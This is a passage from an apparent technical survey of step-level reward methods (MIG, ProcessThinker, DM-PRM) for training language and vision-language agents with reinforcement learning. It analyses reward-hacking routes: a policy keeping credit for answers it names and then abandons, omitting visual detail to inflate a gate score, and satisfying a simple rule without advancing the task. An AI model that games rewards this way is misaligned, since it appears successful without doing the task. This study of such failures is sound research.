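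Another source of step scores is the policy itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure how much each step raises the probability that the policy gives to the known answer. They call this Stepwise Marginal Information Gain, or MIG. After step k, the training program inserts the reference answer y\* and computes

ℓₖ = log P(y\* | question, image, steps 1 to k) / |y\*|

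where |y\*| is the answer's length in tokens. ℓ₀ is the value before any reasoning. A step earns reward only if it sets a new record:

gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − max(ℓ₀, …, ℓₖ₋₁))

Suppose the policy misreads the hat bar and then corrects itself:

| After | Probability of 5 | ℓ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and image | 0.10 | −2.30 | – |
| Umbrella bar read as 14 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat bar misread as 6 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0 |
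| Hat bar corrected to 9 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 1.10 |
| 14 − 9 = 5 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.46 |

The gains add up to 2.25, the difference between the best value and the first. If every increase were rewarded, the correction would receive 2.48 instead of 1.10, and a policy could gain reward by making mistakes and undoing them. Rewarding only new best values removes this incentive, which GUI-Shepherd's rewards may create.

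MIG adds up a rollout's gains, normalises the total within the group, and applies one advantage to all the reasoning tokens. Despite its name, it therefore doesn't give each step separate credit, and the misreading in the example gets the same advantage as the correction. Wang and colleagues also tried distributing the credit among the steps, which gave slightly worse results on text (64.4% against 64.9%).

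MIG can still distinguish between failed attempts because it needs only the reference answer, not a successful attempt. In a test on 225 partial solutions to school mathematics problems, ℓ had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the success rate of 32 continuations, compared with 0.25 for a step's position in the solution. The extra calculations slowed training on text by 7%, far less than running a PRM slowed the text method PRPO.

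For questions with images, a visual gate compares the probability of the answer given the real image with its probability given a blank one. If the difference is small, the gate lowers both the MIG and accuracy rewards. The full method also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses.

### Where the 12.9 points come from

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL policies on visual mathematics and tested them on MathVista, MMStar, ChartQA and MathVerse. These are the average accuracies:

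| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.5 | 51.9 |
| Outcome reward | 54.2 | 63.7 |
| MIG without self-imitation | 53.0 | – |
| MIG without visual gate | 56.1 | – |
| Full MIG method | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| PRM choosing the best of 16 answers | – | 52.6 |

The full method beats the PRM by 12.9 points, but it trains a policy, while the PRM only selects among a policy's answers. Outcome-only training already beats the PRM by 11.1 points, so MIG and its additions account for the remaining 1.8. On text, selection with a PRM scored 77.5%, higher than the full method's 73.5%. Neither comparison tests the PRM as a training reward.

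The smaller policy's results give reason to doubt the step score. Without self-imitation, the method scored 1.2 points below the plain outcome reward, despite still using MIG and the visual gate. Wang and colleagues didn't test an outcome reward combined with self-imitation, so self-imitation might explain much of the gain. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### How a policy could exploit the probability

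The record rule does not penalize falls in probability, so a policy can keep credit for an answer it later abandons. Suppose the correct answer is 5. Writing "perhaps the answer is 5" might raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.90, for a gain of 2.20, which the policy keeps even if it then concludes that the answer is 8. Listing several candidates would also earn credit, because naming the correct one sets a record and naming the others carries no penalty.

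The outcome reward limits this exploit when a group contains a success, because MIG's part of the loss has a weight of only 0.01. GRPO's normalisation cancels small weights in StepGRPO, but it doesn't cancel this one, which applies afterwards. If every attempt in a group is well formatted but fails, however, MIG alone determines which attempts the policy should favour.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the answer more likely, and that longer responses have more chances to set a record. In one of their examples, the trained policy split a trigonometry problem into 19 steps, made an arithmetic error and got the wrong answer. The policy trained on outcomes solved the same problem in five steps.

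The visual gate adds another possible exploit. It multiplies the rewards by

S = σ(5 × (ℓ_real − ℓ_blank − 0.1))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both values of ℓ are calculated with the full written reasoning in place. A response that writes out both bar readings and the subtraction makes the answer predictable without the image. If the probability of 5 is 0.95 in both cases, S is 0.38. If a response leaves out the hat reading, the probability might be 0.60 with the image and 0.15 without it, which makes S almost 1. A correct answer would then earn more when the response says less about the picture.

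Wang and colleagues did not test for this. In their results, the gate raised three of the four scores and lowered the ChartQA score by 0.9 points. In an example they selected, they edited a chart so that a different bar was highest, and only the policy trained with the gate changed its answer.

### Fresh rollouts from every step

*ProcessThinker* applies the Monte Carlo idea behind VisualPRM's labels directly during training. The policy first learns to mark its steps. Each step's reward is then the success rate of several fresh continuations from that step. The trained model outperformed its starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on four video benchmarks, including Video-MMMU and LongVideoBench. That comparison does not separate the effect of the step rewards from the effect of the other training.

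The scores always come from the current policy, so they can't go out of date as a PRM's can. A fluent but useless step gets a higher reward only if the continuations from it do better. Lucky guesses still inflate the scores, as they did for VisualPRM, and a task that no continuation solves still provides no signal.

The main disadvantage is the extra computation. If a response has six equal steps and the policy writes four continuations after each, the continuations contain ten times as much text as the response. A PRM's developers do a similar amount of computation once, to label the training data, but this method repeats it in every update. Long tasks with tools are harder still. To continue from turn 30 of a video edit, the training program would have to restore the whole project as it stood at that turn, then run the remaining turns several times.

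### More attempts instead of step scores

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards can be enough for long tasks if the policy makes enough attempts at each one. With success rate p and n independent rollouts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, and so gives GRPO something to learn from, is

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the policy completes a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with 32. On this view, step rewards make up for a lack of exploration.

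They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps and unit tests check the result. They trained the 14-billion-parameter text model Qwen3-14B on only 90 tasks, with 32 rollouts per task and up to 50 turns per rollout. Its score on the standard test set rose from 32.4% to 83.2%, with up to 100 turns in both tests. A similar recipe with 16 rollouts per task raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

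These are the AppWorld scores when they changed one part of the recipe at a time and tested with 50 turns:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| Partial credit for passing some unit tests | 77.7 |
| No hardest tasks | 73.5 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 |
| Eight rollouts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 |

The run with groups of eight scored 16.4 points lower, but it also trained on a quarter as many rollouts in total. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal computation the most important missing check. The partial-credit result isn't evidence against PRMs either, because the share of unit tests passed is still a score for the final outcome. None of their runs rewarded individual turns.

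Wider exploration also has a limit. In the toy model where each turn succeeds 95% of the time, 32 rollouts reduce the share of 60-turn groups with no success from 69% to 22%. At 100 turns, the share is still 83% with 32 rollouts, and an even chance of at least one success requires about 117. *Explore More, Drift Less* used about 2,700 GPU-hours for its text-only AppWorld run. The recipe also depends on an automatic check of the result, and no such check exists for a film trailer, although outcome rewards from a model judge did improve the video-editing agent.

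*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that the advantage of turn rewards over a sparse outcome reward grew exponentially with task length on synthetic tasks. *FALCA* (2026) trains agents to search for information. About 66% of its groups had identical outcome rewards, and adding rewards for turns and longer segments raised the average score from 61.2 to 64.7.

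### Asking a general model about each step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a model that somebody else has already trained. Their method, DM-PRM, sends the log of a rollout to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each step, it asks whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The training program turns the answer p into a credit

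c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

and adds it, times a weight, to the advantage of that step's tokens. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. Because of the minimum of 0.1, scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 produce credits no larger than 0.15 in either direction, instead of the 1.34 they reach under GRPO.

Both test environments use text. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks in up to 50 steps, and in WebShop, it has to buy a product that fits a description. Before the first update, every rollout failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups. These are success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight rollouts per task:

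| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

DM-PRM raised GRPO's results by 13 to 29 points. GraphGPO achieved most of this gain without a judge, though its runs also used more detailed descriptions of the state. It works out step credit from the outcomes of rollouts that pass through the same state, even if their wording differs. Such methods need recurring states, which are easier to find in a small text world than in video.

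The scores could still reinforce the wrong behavior. In WebShop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average, while its searches scored 0.46. Comparing every step with the overall mean of 0.20 taught the agent to browse more and buy less, much like the video-editing agent that kept inspecting shots. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. Credits within each kind of action then add up to zero, so a policy can't gain just by searching more. The problem was visible in the average scores before the first update, and developers could check other judges the same way.

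A simple rule did not work as a substitute. It gave a score of 1 to any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 updates, it succeeded in 11% of familiar rooms, compared with 37% for GRPO and 72% for DM-PRM.

DM-PRM needs no step labels for training, but it does need task knowledge. The ALFWorld question lists which moves count as useful, and the researchers chose the WebShop wording by testing four versions on scripted episodes with labelled steps. The log given to the scorer also includes whether the attempt succeeded. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run, and the runs finished sooner than GRPO's because the attempts became shorter. Fan and colleagues did not compare DM-PRM with GRPO using 32 rollouts per task, so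 their results don't rule out Pu and colleagues' explanation.

For tasks with images, the scorer would need either a reliable text log or the ability to read the images. Reading the images brings back the errors that Perceval was built to catch. A simulator can sometimes avoid this problem. *ZeroVLN* (2026) trains a vision-language model to navigate and rewards it in each round for getting closer to the goal, so failed attempts still receive different rewards without any model judging them.
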